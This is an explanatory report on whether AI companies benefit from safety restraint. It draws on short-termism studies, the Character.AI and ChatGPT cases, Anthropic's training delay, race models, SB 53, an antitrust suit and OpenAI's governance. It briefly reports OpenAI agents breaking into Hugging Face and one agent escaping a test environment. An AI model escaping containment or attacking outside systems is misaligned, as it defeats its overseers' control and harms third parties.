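On the day of the meeting, a proposal that narrowly passed raised the company's share price by 1.14 per cent compared with one that narrowly failed, after allowing for general market movements. That is roughly $162 million for the median company in the sample, which was worth about $14.2 billion. Operating performance dipped slightly in the first year and improved later. The companies also spent more on research, obtained more patents and scored better on their treatment of employees and the environment.

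Of the studies discussed here, this one gives the strongest evidence of cause and effect. But only 65 of the votes fell within five points of the threshold, so the results depend heavily on a small number of companies. The votes also weren't binding, although long-term pay did rise after proposals passed. Flammer and Bansal warn that their results apply to companies with activist shareholders, which in practice means large listed ones. The results may not apply to a young AI company whose founder controls the votes.

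Managers in these companies seem to have been less patient than shareholders. Shareholders proposed the longer-term pay, and the share price rose as soon as they won. If investors had cared only about the next quarter, they would have marked the shares down, because profits were about to dip.

In the finance chiefs' survey, 78 per cent of executives were willing to sacrifice some value to keep profits smooth. Flammer and Bansal cite it as showing that 78 per cent would give up worthwhile projects to avoid missing a quarterly forecast, which is a slightly different claim.

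### A shortcut that companies may want

Terry (2023), in *The Macro Impact of Short-Termism*, searched company accounts for the cuts that executives had admitted to. He studied about 1,500 listed American companies between 1990 and 2018 and compared those that just met analysts' profit forecasts with those that just missed. If luck alone decided whether a company just met or just missed its forecast, the two groups should look alike.

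Research spending grew 4.4 percentage points more slowly at companies that just met their forecasts than at those that just missed, and their patenting also grew more slowly over the next four years. Spending on buildings and equipment showed no clear difference. This pattern fits the suspicion that some companies cut research to meet their forecasts. American accounting rules subtract research spending from profit immediately but spread the cost of a factory over many years, so cutting research raises this year's profit much more than cutting the same amount from factory spending.

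Executives had a personal reason to meet forecasts. Those who narrowly met the forecast earned 3.6 per cent more than those who narrowly missed it, and were less likely to leave the company in the following year.

Terry says that these comparisons don't show the effect of meeting a target. Healthier companies can more easily absorb a last-minute cut, so they may be more common among those that just meet their targets.

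To estimate the wider cost, he built a model of the economy and fitted it to the data. In the model, managers like research because it makes their company bigger, and they would spend too much on it if left alone. Boards respond by penalising them for missing profit targets. The penalties stop some good projects but more bad ones, and on balance they raise a company's value by about 1 per cent.

Cutting research still harms society, because other companies learn from research they didn't pay for. Terry estimates that the pressure slows economic growth by 0.05 percentage points a year and leaves people about 1 per cent worse off.

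If Terry is right, short-termism of this kind is a sensible way for a company to control its managers, but everyone else bears the loss. The 1 per cent gain depends heavily on the assumption that managers overspend on research, though, and a model with overly cautious managers would give a different result. The finding also doesn't apply neatly to AI. In Terry's model, society would benefit from more research than companies choose to do, while many people who worry about frontier AI think companies are doing some kinds of research too fast.

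### Whether shielding managers helps

People who blame impatient investors for companies' short-term choices often want to protect managers from investor pressure, for example by making directors harder to remove. Three sceptics doubt that short-termism is a serious problem or that this protection would solve it.

Investment has fallen faster in Europe and Japan, where companies depend less on stock markets, than in the United States, and American corporate research spending has grown faster than the economy since the 1970s. The law professor Mark Roe argues in *Looking for the Economy-Wide Effects of Stock Market Short-Termism* (2021) that the opposite would have happened if the stock market were making companies invest too little. Companies have paid shareholders huge sums, but new borrowing and share issues have roughly replaced the money, and much of it has gone to smaller companies.

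That is hard to reconcile with claims of a national crisis. A smaller problem is still possible, because research may have risen less than it would have without the pressure. Terry's estimated loss of 0.05 percentage points a year is too small to detect by comparing American and Japanese trends.

Steven Kaplan, a finance professor at the University of Chicago, pointed out in a 2017 paper, *Are U.S. Companies Too Short-Term Oriented?*, that corporate profits were close to record highs, even though critics had been warning since around 1980 that American companies were sacrificing their future. Kaplan also thought that if listed companies were neglecting good long-term projects, venture capital funds should have earned exceptional returns by financing them, but in recent years they mostly hadn't.

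His argument is strong against the claim that short-termism ruins companies in general. But profits can stay high because companies face little competition, and average profits can be high even when some companies have wrecked themselves.

Lucian Bebchuk, whose work with Tallarita questioned companies' promises to stakeholders, has also studied activist hedge funds, which buy a stake in a company and press for changes such as selling a division or paying more cash to shareholders. Critics say the share price jumps, the fund sells, and the company does worse later. In *The Long-Term Effects of Hedge Fund Activism*, Bebchuk, Brav and Jiang (2015) followed companies for five years after about 2,000 such interventions between 1994 and 2007.

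They found no later decline in operating performance and no reversal of the initial rise in the share price. Companies also did not do badly in the three years after the fund sold its shares. These results held even for the campaigns critics dislike most, those that cut investment or used hostile tactics. One measure of performance, the company's market value relative to its assets, was higher three to five years later than at the time of the intervention.

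Hedge funds, however, tend to target companies that are doing worse than others in their industry, and some of those would have recovered anyway. Bebchuk and colleagues controlled for past performance, but Cremers, Masconale and Sepe (2016) note in *Activist Hedge Funds and the Corporation* that some studies find activism harmful in the long run after accounting for how funds pick their targets.

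Managers may also make short-sighted decisions because they fear an activist investor, and a study of actual interventions would miss this. Bebchuk (2013), in *The Myth that Insulating Boards Serves Long-Term Value*, accepts that this can happen. But he replies that the same fear discourages laziness and empire building, which also hurt companies in the long run, and that companies with better-protected boards have tended to be worth less and perform worse.

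The evidence on protected boards is disputed. Amihud, Schmid and Davidoff Solomon find in *Settling the Staggered Board Debate* that staggering directors' terms, as craigslist's owners did against eBay, has no significant effect on a company's value on average. This result could mean that protection does nothing, or that it helps some companies and harms others by about the same amount.

None of these studies measures harm to people outside the company in the way the argument about AI requires. Even the social cost Terry measures comes from missed research, not injuries. Roe (2022) points out in *What Is Stock Market Short-Termism?* that a company that leaks toxins into the groundwater every year for decades has a long-term strategy, and that making its shareholders more patient wouldn't clean the water. For AI companies, then, the useful questions are who gained from a decision, who was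 harmed by it, and when.

### Character.AI

Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas developed a chatbot at Google and left in 2021 after the company refused to release it. They founded Character.AI, whose users talk to invented characters. Fortune (2026) reports that Google rehired both men in August 2024 and licensed some of the start-up's technology in a deal worth $2.7 billion.

By then the product had been available to teenagers for about two years. Several families later sued, claiming that their children had died by suicide or harmed themselves after using it, according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026). In October 2025 the company barred teenagers from its chatbots. Nolan's *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits* (2025) describes growing legal and regulatory pressure at the time. In January 2026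 the company settled with families, and Kentucky sued it the same month. Bloomberg Law's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids’ Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026) calls Kentucky's case the first by a state over harm from a chatbot.

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026 under Chapter 11, which lets an American company keep operating while it reorganises or sells itself. Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* puts its debts at more than $50 million. The court approved auction rules on 4 November, according to the company's *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). In early December the company announced a winning bid of just over $32 million, subject to the court's approval. The bid was about 1 per cent of what Google had paid two years earlier for some of the technology and the two founders.

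Character.AI rushed out a product that Google, its founders' previous employer, had thought too risky, and five years after they left Google the company was bankrupt. But the lawsuits may not have been the main cause, so the case may support the proverb less than it seems to. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) quotes a court filing in which the company blamed its high costs, "coupled with potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement". Law360's summary mentions only the cost of development. Futurism had reported in 2025 that Character.AI had always struggled to earn revenue. If the company had been more careful, with no teenage users and slower growth, it might have run out of money sooner.

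Moving fast paid off for the founders, who made the early decisions. They received their money in August 2024, before the families' lawsuits and 26 months before the bankruptcy. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that Shazeer alone made hundreds of millions of dollars from the Google deal. Bloomberg Law's *Character.AI, Google Sued Again Over Chatbot Harm to Children* (2025) quotes one of the September 2025 complaints as alleging that the programmers "walked away a billion dollars richer". The families suffered the worst of the harm, and the company's creditors and remaining owners bore most of the later financial loss.

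The families also sued Google, arguing that it was responsible for technology that began in its laboratories. Google joined Character.AI in the January 2026 settlement.

### Google's caution and ChatGPT

Google also showed restraint when it refused to release the chatbot, and at first that decision looked expensive. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Two months later, analysts at the bank UBS estimated that it had 100 million monthly users, which made it the fastest-growing consumer application they had seen. OpenAI had been a research laboratory that few people outside the industry knew. It became a household name and is now worth close to $1 trillion.

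Google had technology comparable to OpenAI's but had held it back. It lost the chance to be first, along with the engineers who wanted to launch. In 2024 it paid $2.7 billion, partly to get two of them back. By any simple measure, OpenAI did better by moving quickly than Google did by waiting.

But Google's caution wasn't necessarily far-sighted. CNBC reported in December 2022 that Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI work, told staff that the company had more reputation to lose than a start-up if its chatbot got facts wrong. That concern was about the long-run value of the business. Google also earned most of its money from advertisements beside search results, and a chatbot that answered questions directly might have reduced that income. If Google held back its chatbot to protect that year's advertising revenue, the decision was short-sighted, whatever its effect on safety.

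In February 2023 Google also hurried to present Bard, its rival to ChatGPT, and an advertisement for the chatbot contained a mistake about a space telescope. Shares in Google's parent company, Alphabet, fell by nearly 8 per cent in a day, wiping out about $100 billion. Yet by early 2026 Alphabet was worth around $4 trillion, roughly three times its value when ChatGPT came out. Investors could see no lasting damage from either the late start or the embarrassing launch.

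In early 2023 the comparison seemed to prove that caution was ruinous. By 2026 both companies had become enormously valuable, and the main lesson may be that a rich company can survive being late. A start-up with the same scruples might not have lasted long enough to catch up.

### A lawsuit and a lost customer

OpenAI's speed has brought it customers and legal trouble. According to the *Los Angeles Times*, California sued the company in November 2026 over its agents' break-in at Hugging Face, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. The case is only weeks old, and nobody knows what it will cost. Nobody outside the company knows whether OpenAI skipped any precautions, or what it saved if it did.

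Amodei considers the economic damage from OpenAI's incidents minimal, so compensation alone would be small. A $1 billion award would far exceed that damage but equal only about 0.1 per cent of OpenAI's value. An order to slow down or change how it tests its agents could easily cost more. The suit might also frighten business customers or encourage other states to sue, and those effects would be harder to estimate.

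Anthropic's dispute with the US defence department shows how quickly restraint can hurt a company's business. The department wanted to use the company's Claude models for any lawful purpose, but in early 2026 Anthropic refused to allow their use for mass surveillance of Americans or in weapons that select and attack targets without human control. President Trump then told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the department labelled the company a supply-chain risk, which also threatened its sales to military contractors. OpenAI quickly reached its own agreement with the department.

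Anthropic's defence contract was worth up to $200 million, a modest sum for a company of its size. Its executives told a court that the wider damage could cost the company billions of dollars in sales in 2026.

Anthropic also gained after the refusal. Within days of the government's order, Claude was the most popular free app in Apple's US App Store. Anthropic had reported annualised revenue of $14 billion that February, and Morningstar's figures imply about $65 billion by July. Some customers and recruits may have come because of the refusal, as Amodei says they often do. But demand for AI coding tools was soaring anyway, and growth that fast could hide a loss of several billion dollars. The net cost of the refusal is unknown because nobody can observe how Anthropic would have done if it had given in. It is also possible that the refusal was right even though it lost money.

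### Why a few cases prove little

Character.AI and ChatGPT are a poor sample for judging how shortcuts affect companies, because both cases are famous for how they turned out. The first can be used to argue that shortcuts ruin companies, and the second that they help.

Judging whether cutting corners makes companies more likely to fail requires counting the failures and survivors among both those that cut corners and those that didn't. Suppose 1,000 start-ups cut corners on safety and 100 of them collapse in scandal, while another 1,000 are careful and 200 of them quietly run out of money because they launched too late. Cutting corners halved the risk of failure, but a journalist looking for lessons would find 100 dramatic stories about recklessness and almost none about excessive care. The bias can also run the other way, because people who take risks and succeed get admiring biographies,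 while those who take the same risks and fail don't.

Another difficulty is that the most important risks in frontier AI are very unlikely to cause harm, so OpenAI, Google and Anthropic could all take them for years without adding a single case to the evidence.

### The day Anthropic's shares rose

On 30 November 2026, before the stock market opened, Amodei announced that Anthropic was delaying the training of its next model. The company was giving up staff time as well as weeks. It had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work, and it was moving more than 100 others from the teams that build its models, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. The shares opened about 7 per cent higher. They closed up 15.9 per cent, at $106.45, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety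 concerns* (2026).

The delay didn't cause the collapse in the share price that a chief executive who fears the stock market might have expected. But the rise doesn't show that investors reward restraint, because it is far too large to attribute comfortably to six weeks of safety work. Even at Anthropic's private valuation of $965 billion, 7 per cent is nearly $68 billion. More than half of the day's gain also came after the opening, when investors had already heard about the delay.

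Investors also had other news to trade on. Nolan reports that rumours had spread through the industry over the weekend that Anthropic had made a major breakthrough in using AI to defeat encryption. The company hadn't confirmed the rumours, and some experts thought they were overblown. But an investor who believed them might have concluded that Anthropic's technology was further ahead than anyone had realised, and Monday morning was the first chance to buy. A general rise in technology shares would also have lifted the price.

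Investors could also have liked the delay for reasons unrelated to safety. They may have taken it as a sign that Anthropic felt secure in its lead, or hoped it would postpone some spending on computing power. Some may have expected Amodei's call for a slower industry to succeed and liked the prospect of weaker competition. Thompson pointed out that a slowdown would help the companies already in front.

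Economists normally handle such problems by estimating how a share usually moves and averaging over many similar events. Flammer and Bansal needed hundreds of votes to detect an effect of 1.14 per cent, because a single company's shares often move by 2 per cent or more in a day for unrelated reasons. They also excluded companies with fewer than 15 days of earlier trading in the period used to estimate normal movements. Anthropic would not have qualified, because it had been listed since 19 November and was on its seventh day of trading.

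A better test would cover many delays at many companies, including delays that leaders didn't time or present to please investors. It would compare these companies' share prices with those of similar companies over several years. AI companies have not yet announced enough delays for anyone to run this test.

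## What a duty of restraint means when rivals do not hold back

Anthropic's delay did not oblige OpenAI, Google or any other company to wait. If one company spends three months fixing its flawed model while a rival releases a similar one, customers move to the rival, and the less careful company may end up in the lead. An executive could accept every argument for a duty to the public and still think that holding back would do no good unless rivals did the same.

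### A game with two companies

Suppose two companies share a market worth $20 billion in profit. If both hold back or both rush, they split it evenly. If only one rushes, it takes $16 billion and leaves its rival $4 billion. Each company that rushes also raises the chance of a disaster that would damage the whole industry, which lowers both companies' expected profits by $3 billion each.

| | B holds back | B rushes |
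|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | A $10 billion, B $10 billion | A $1 billion, B $13 billion |
| **A rushes** | A $13 billion, B $1 billion | A $4 billion, B $4 billion |

Whatever B does, A makes $3 billion more by rushing, and the same is true for B. So both rush and make $4 billion each, when each could have made $10 billion if both had held back. Managers in Stein's model of the stock market face the same prisoner's dilemma.

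The table leaves out harm to the public. Suppose each company that rushes does an expected $30 billion of harm to outsiders. If B rushes anyway, A's restraint costs A $3 billion and cuts the expected harm from $60 billion to $30 billion, which is well worth it for society. The objection to acting alone works only if the harm from each company doesn't add up this way. Attackers may need only one model to shut down a hospital, and if B's model already gives them enough help, A protects few patients by waiting. But if the danger is AI agents that escape their developer's control, a second reckless company adds to the risk.

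*Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models a race between several teams to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability level and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Only the winner's precautions matter, and its safety level is the probability that its AI causes no disaster.

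A team scores 1 if it wins safely and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. If a rival wins safely, the team scores 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind which team wins safely, while one with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's safe win is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by an amount *d*. To overtake a leader with safety level *s*, the follower must cut its own safety to just below *s* − *d*, which is then its chance of a good outcome. If it lets the leader win, it expects *s*(1 − *e*). It will stay behind as long as

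*s* − *d* ≤ *s*(1 − *e*), which means *s* ≤ *d*/*e*.

The leader can therefore choose a safety level as high as its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1, without losing the race. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, its safety level is 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80 per cent. If the enmity falls to 0.5, the chance of disaster falls to 60 per cent. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also found that extra teams, or better information about one another's capabilities, can make the race more dangerous.

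They model a single race with one winner, in which precautions always slow a competitor down and there are no customers, treaties or laws. The AI industry isn't much like that so far, because several companies release models every few months and share the market. It would be more like that if a small lead could quickly grow into a permanent one. Amodei wrote in September 2026 that progress had sped up drastically since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI, a process called recursive self-improvement.

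### What would make holding back pay

Companies that compete repeatedly can respond to what a rival did last time. Suppose A and B each hold back for as long as the other does, and rush ever after if the other rushes once. Breaking the arrangement gains a company $3 billion now but costs it $6 billion in every later round, the difference between $10 billion and $4 billion. If *q* is the chance that each round will be followed by another, holding back pays when

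3 < 6*q*/(1 − *q*),

which is true whenever *q* is above one third. If one release could settle the race for good, there may be no later round in which to lose the $6 billion, and the arrangement collapses.

It also depends on companies noticing what their rivals do. If B took two rounds to discover that A had cut its tests short, A would gain $3 billion twice before losing anything, and *q* would have to be above about 58 per cent.

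Publishing companies' safety records could make restraint more profitable than rushing, even in a single round. Suppose a company that rushed would lose $4 billion of business to a rival that held back. The company that rushed alone would make $9 billion, less than the $10 billion it would make if it held back too. Its careful rival would make $5 billion, more than the $4 billion it would make if it also rushed.

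A fine of more than $3 billion on each company that rushed would also be enough. A penalty shared by the whole industry could work too, for example if governments shut down every AI company after one company's disaster. But each company's expected loss from a rush would have to rise from $3 billion to more than $6 billion, and a careful company would suffer for its rival's recklessness.

### Amodei's race to the top

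Anthropic's strategy is to change these incentives without waiting for a law. Amodei calls it a "race to the top", in contrast to a race to the bottom, in which commercial pressure makes every company less careful. In his November essay, he explains that he means showing that a responsible practice is possible and letting market forces push other companies to copy it. He does not mean building safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI.

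Hiring is one such force. When recruits choose Anthropic because of one of its practices, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, and he writes that those companies almost always take more interest in the practice afterwards. He thinks customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect, and compares the process to Adam Smith's invisible hand. Rivals can also adopt the safety research that Anthropic publishes.

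His September essay produced a quick example. Anthropic promised to give outside evaluators access much like an employee's, with desks, badges, company laptops and the right to publish what they found. *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Altman said within a day that OpenAI would do the same. But giving evaluators a desk is a far smaller sacrifice than falling months behind. Losing the lead is the sacrifice that matters most in a race, and rivals have much less reason to copy a practice that requires it.

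Amodei admits "a real tension" in the strategy. The leading company can do more to push other companies to do better, but being ahead also speeds up the whole field. He thinks Anthropic has handled this imperfectly, but that its record supports the strategy overall. He adds in a footnote that a company can have some of this influence without being in the lead.

In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) uses that concession to argue that a company has less reason to stay in front if it can set an example from second place. He argues that Anthropic encourages its rivals to adopt better practices but also to race towards superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), for which he considers even Anthropic's practices woefully inadequate. He also suspects that some job candidates praise a practice mainly to fit in at Anthropic, which would give other companies a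 false idea of how much recruits care about it.

Some safety researchers think the damage started before Anthropic existed. Amodei co-led the OpenAI team that built the language models GPT-2 and GPT-3, and GPT-3 led other companies to build larger models. It is hard to say how much sooner this brought today's AI, since Google had comparable technology and was holding it back.

Dave Karpf (2026), who studies technology and politics, objects in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* to letting the industry set its own pace. He accepts that Amodei is sincere and agrees with him that commercial incentives can produce a race to the bottom. But Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei called for a slowdown. Karpf argues that all of Amodei's proposals would benefit Anthropic, and that the company could revise any that got in its way.

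Karpf is particularly doubtful about the evaluators. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf points out that banks have those supervisors because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. He argues that evaluators who earned a fifth as much as the Anthropic staff beside them would eventually apply for jobs there. If the industry's funders matched staff pay, the evaluators would depend on the industry. Karpf compares the arrangement to Enron's relationship with its auditor, Arthur Andersen.

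This is a strong objection to evaluators whom a company invites and can send away. It is weaker against Amodei's wider position, because he wants the law to require evaluators at every frontier company. Anthropic's interest in a rule doesn't make the rule bad, since it could still protect hospital patients. But that interest is a good reason for someone other than Anthropic to draft the rule.

### How much time a delay buys

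Amodei wrote in September that even an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger. Anthropic's own steps would add much less time. Besides delaying its next training run, the company has promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

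The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated the effects (Lifland, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, 2026). Gould and Bostock used the group's model to estimate the delay to superintelligence (*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, 2026).

| Measure | Lifland's median estimate | Gould and Bostock's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week training delay | Dangerous capabilities arrive 2–3 days later | None given |
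| 14-day wait for every new model | Full automation of AI research arrives about 2 weeks later | Superintelligence arrives 37 days later |
| 60- to 90-day wait for every new model | Full automation of AI research arrives about 2 months later | Superintelligence arrives 126 days later (60-day wait) |

A waiting period has small effects because research continues during it. The company can also keep using its previous model, which is only slightly worse.

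The two sets of estimates come from one model, so their rough agreement is not independent confirmation. Lifland thinks the figure of two to three days is slightly too low. The figure also doesn't measure the security improvements Anthropic wanted the six weeks for, which could be worthwhile even if dangerous AI arrives on almost the same date. Still, none of these measures comes close to a year.

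Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the AI industry to a car driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 kilometres an hour. He wants the car to stop, and had thought Amodei was offering to slow to 50. After seeing the 14-day promise, he changed that figure to 85.

Lifland also wants a pause, to gain time and show China that the United States is serious about negotiating. He expects making superintelligence safe to take many years, much longer than the American lead over China. If negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race, he would have the United States resume development as slowly as it could without losing. Amodei considers a pause neither feasible nor desirable, partly because an authoritarian state might build powerful AI first.

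### "If we don't, someone worse will"

That is the two-company objection applied to countries, and companies also use it about each other. Lawfare quotes Anthropic calling its strategy "a calculated bet". The company believes that if powerful AI is coming anyway, it is better for developers who care about safety to be at the frontier than to leave it to others.

Whether that is a good reason to take part depends on a few quantities. Suppose a rival working alone would have a 20 per cent chance of causing a disaster. A more careful company could join the race and, if it won, would have only a 10 per cent chance of causing one. But the competition would make the rival hurry, raising the rival's risk to 25 per cent. If the careful company wins with probability *w*, joining reduces the total risk when

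*w* × 10% + (1 − *w*) × 25% < 20%.

Joining helps if the company has an even chance of winning, because the total risk is then 17.5 per cent. It makes things worse if the chance is only one in four, which puts the total at about 21 per cent. It also makes things worse if the chance is even but the company is only slightly safer than its rival, with a risk of 18 per cent instead of 10, which puts the total at 21.5 per cent. So the "someone worse" argument can justify taking part only for a company that is much safer than its rivals, has a good chance of affecting the outcome and doesn't speed up the race too much.

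But the company estimates these numbers itself and stands to make a fortune if they favour joining. In May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that if AI was going to happen anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. They helped found OpenAI that year. Amodei later left OpenAI because he feared it didn't take the dangers seriously enough, and co-founded Anthropic. Each founder may have been sincere, but the companies can't all be the most careful, and together they have sped up the race.

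In *Principles for the AGI Race*, William Saunders, a former OpenAI researcher, uses the Manhattan Project as a warning. There were plausible arguments for joining it, and later for using the bomb on Japan as a lesser horror that would prevent a greater one. He therefore prefers principles that limit the damage if one's reasoning is wrong, and that help people tell a necessary race from "a hubristic self-delusion". A company could, for example, announce in advance what evidence would make it stop. Amodei says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, but Anthropic itself would make that judgement.

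Even a company that is right to take part needs a separate reason for each shortcut. If a rival's model already gives attackers the same help, releasing the flawed model on Monday may add little harm. But if the rival's model doesn't have the flaw, the release endangers patients who would otherwise have been safe. Losing customers to a rival isn't a good enough reason, because anyone selling a harmful product in a competitive market could give it, including Hungary's paprika makers.

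### Rules for every company

A law that applies to every company changes all their incentives at once, so none has to trust the others or accept a loss alone. Friedman's followers want the law to set limits on companies, and Strine prefers binding regulation to voluntary restraint. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies describe "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" and ask the US government to support an international effort to find ways to control the pace of AI development.

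Existing American laws mostly require companies to disclose what they do. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, makes large developers publish a safety framework, report on their testing when they release a new frontier model, and tell the state about critical safety incidents. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei says Anthropic supported this law and similar ones in New York and Illinois because nobody yet knew exactly what form the dangers would take, and badly aimed rules could have done little good. Now that the risks are clearer, he wants the government to treat frontier models more like aircraft, by requiring tests and having the power to block a release.

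His November essay sets out five principles for a federal law. Parekh (2026) summarises them in the newsletter *AI: Reset to Zero*.

| Amodei's principle | What SB 53 requires |
|---|---|
| Assess risks whenever training or internal use of a frontier model begins, and disclose serious incidents | Publish risk assessments at release and report critical incidents to the state |
| Pass tests by the government or licensed outsiders, who could lead it to block a release or internal training | Describe the company's own tests; no official approval |
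| Give embedded evaluators access much like an employee's | Disclose how far outside evaluators took part; no duty to admit them |
| Wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next one | No waiting period |
| Halt training or release at set capability levels unless safety has kept pace | Publish the company's own danger thresholds |

SB 53's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. In the two-company game, a company gains $3 billion by rushing, so a fine of that size would hardly affect its decision. An order blocking the release would remove the gain.

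Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum that states could exceed in most areas. He also wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they followed every rule. Mowshowitz agrees on both points. Lifland supports the outside tests and evaluators and would let the government block models. He expects bitter arguments about borderline cases, but thinks that is better than trusting companies to weigh the risks of their own products. He would replace capability thresholds with limits on the computing power that companies may use for AI research.

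### When a joint slowdown breaks competition law

Companies could try to escape the race sooner by agreeing to slow down. But the Sherman Act, the main American competition law, forbids agreements between rivals that unreasonably restrain trade. An agreement to slow down is bound to look suspicious because A and B each make $6 billion more when they hold back together, just as two petrol stations would make more by agreeing to keep prices high.

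On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's first essay, four paying AI subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that they built their case almost entirely on public statements and did not claim that the safety concerns were fake. Amodei had written that some safety talks between rivals would need a narrow government waiver. Altman then said OpenAI did not intend to wait for one, and OpenAI's policy chief confirmed that it had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs say this shows that the companies understood the legal risk and went ahead.

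Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports that the plaintiffs don't object to each company slowing down on its own. A careful company that does this is legally safe but loses ground to its rivals. If companies agree to slow down together, they keep their positions but risk paying triple damages.

AI companies have asked Congress and regulators for an antitrust exemption. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that the administration compared the request to digging a moat to keep competitors out. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call it a ruse. The lawyer Evan Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, thinks companies already have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. His view is more plausible for sharing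 test methods or incident reports than for agreeing on release dates. Constantin notes that companies can't request a waiver in the EU because it abolished individual exemptions in 2004.

A statute would avoid much of this problem, since companies that obey a legal limit aren't making a private agreement. The plaintiffs stress that no agency had ordered the companies to slow down.

### What rivals have offered

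Musk answered Amodei's September essay with "Dario is right", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also agreed. Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for 'Pacing' AI Development* (2026) reports that Altman expected the shift towards safety to have drawbacks but thought it worthwhile. Parekh notes that Jensen Huang dissented. He heads Nvidia, a chipmaker that could lose sales if the race slowed.

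David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, told Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down voluntarily and ask for nothing in return (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). He would rely on product liability to discipline the industry, but some disasters could be too large for a company to pay for.

Altman, Brockman and OpenAI made their own proposal in *People must remain in control of the future* on 30 November, the day of Amodei's second essay. It calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Companies would have to show they had enough safeguards before passing each threshold (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). OpenAI argues that without shared rules, careful companies will fall behind. In September, it stopped work on its strongest models for a time after one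 of its agents escaped from a test environment, and it writes that the pause came "at a real competitive cost".

OpenAI suggests measuring capability by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, and has published its own scores. A common measure would make a limit easier to enforce, but without a limit, the measure could make the race more dangerous. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found that teams take more risks when they know how close their rivals are.

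OpenAI does not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies obeyed it, or what would happen to a company that didn't. Until someone settles those points, A and B would each still make $3 billion more by rushing.

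## OpenAI: from nonprofit to public benefit corporation

A company that can't get its rivals to accept limits can still decide who inside it can turn down a profitable risk. A mission guardian is a person or body that has the power to put a company's stated mission ahead of its investors' wishes. At OpenAI, the board of a nonprofit has that power. The board used it to dismiss the chief executive in 2023, but he was back within five days.

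### A charity that needed investors

Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Greg Brockman and others founded OpenAI in 2015 as a tax-exempt nonprofit. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026) quotes OpenAI's original aim of advancing digital intelligence for humanity's benefit, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". OpenAI had no shareholders, and its directors chose their own successors, so donors could stop giving but couldn't vote the directors out.

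In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI also promised to stop competing with and start helping any other project that shared its values, took safety seriously and came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people at most kinds of work), though OpenAI would judge for itself whether a project qualified. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that opposed OpenAI's later restructuring, says this commitment distinguishes OpenAI's mission from that of an ordinary AI company.

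By 2019 the directors had concluded that donations would not pay for their plans. To take a $1 billion investment from Microsoft, they moved the staff and the business into a for-profit subsidiary, which the nonprofit's board controlled. OpenAI warned investors that they should think of their money "in the spirit of a donation", and that the company's duty to its mission came before any obligation to make a profit. Microsoft later committed up to $13 billion and came to own 49 per cent of the subsidiary, but it could not choose the directors.

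OpenAI also capped what investors and employees could earn. The first investors could receive up to 100 times their money, so someone who put in $10 million could receive up to $1 billion. Any further profit on that investment would go to the nonprofit. The cap mattered only if OpenAI became extraordinarily profitable, as it might if it built AGI. Investors who had reached their limit would then earn nothing more from another risky release.

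### Five days in November 2023

On 17 November 2023, four of the nonprofit's six directors dismissed Altman as chief executive and removed him from the board. The four were Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and the outsiders Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo. Brockman, the sixth director, resigned in protest. Microsoft had only a few minutes' notice.

The directors had the legal power to do this, and they appear to have owed the investors nothing beyond carrying out the mission. According to Fried and Reiter, Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told the directors that their duty could not be to let the company die, and one director replied that its destruction "could be consistent with the board's mission".

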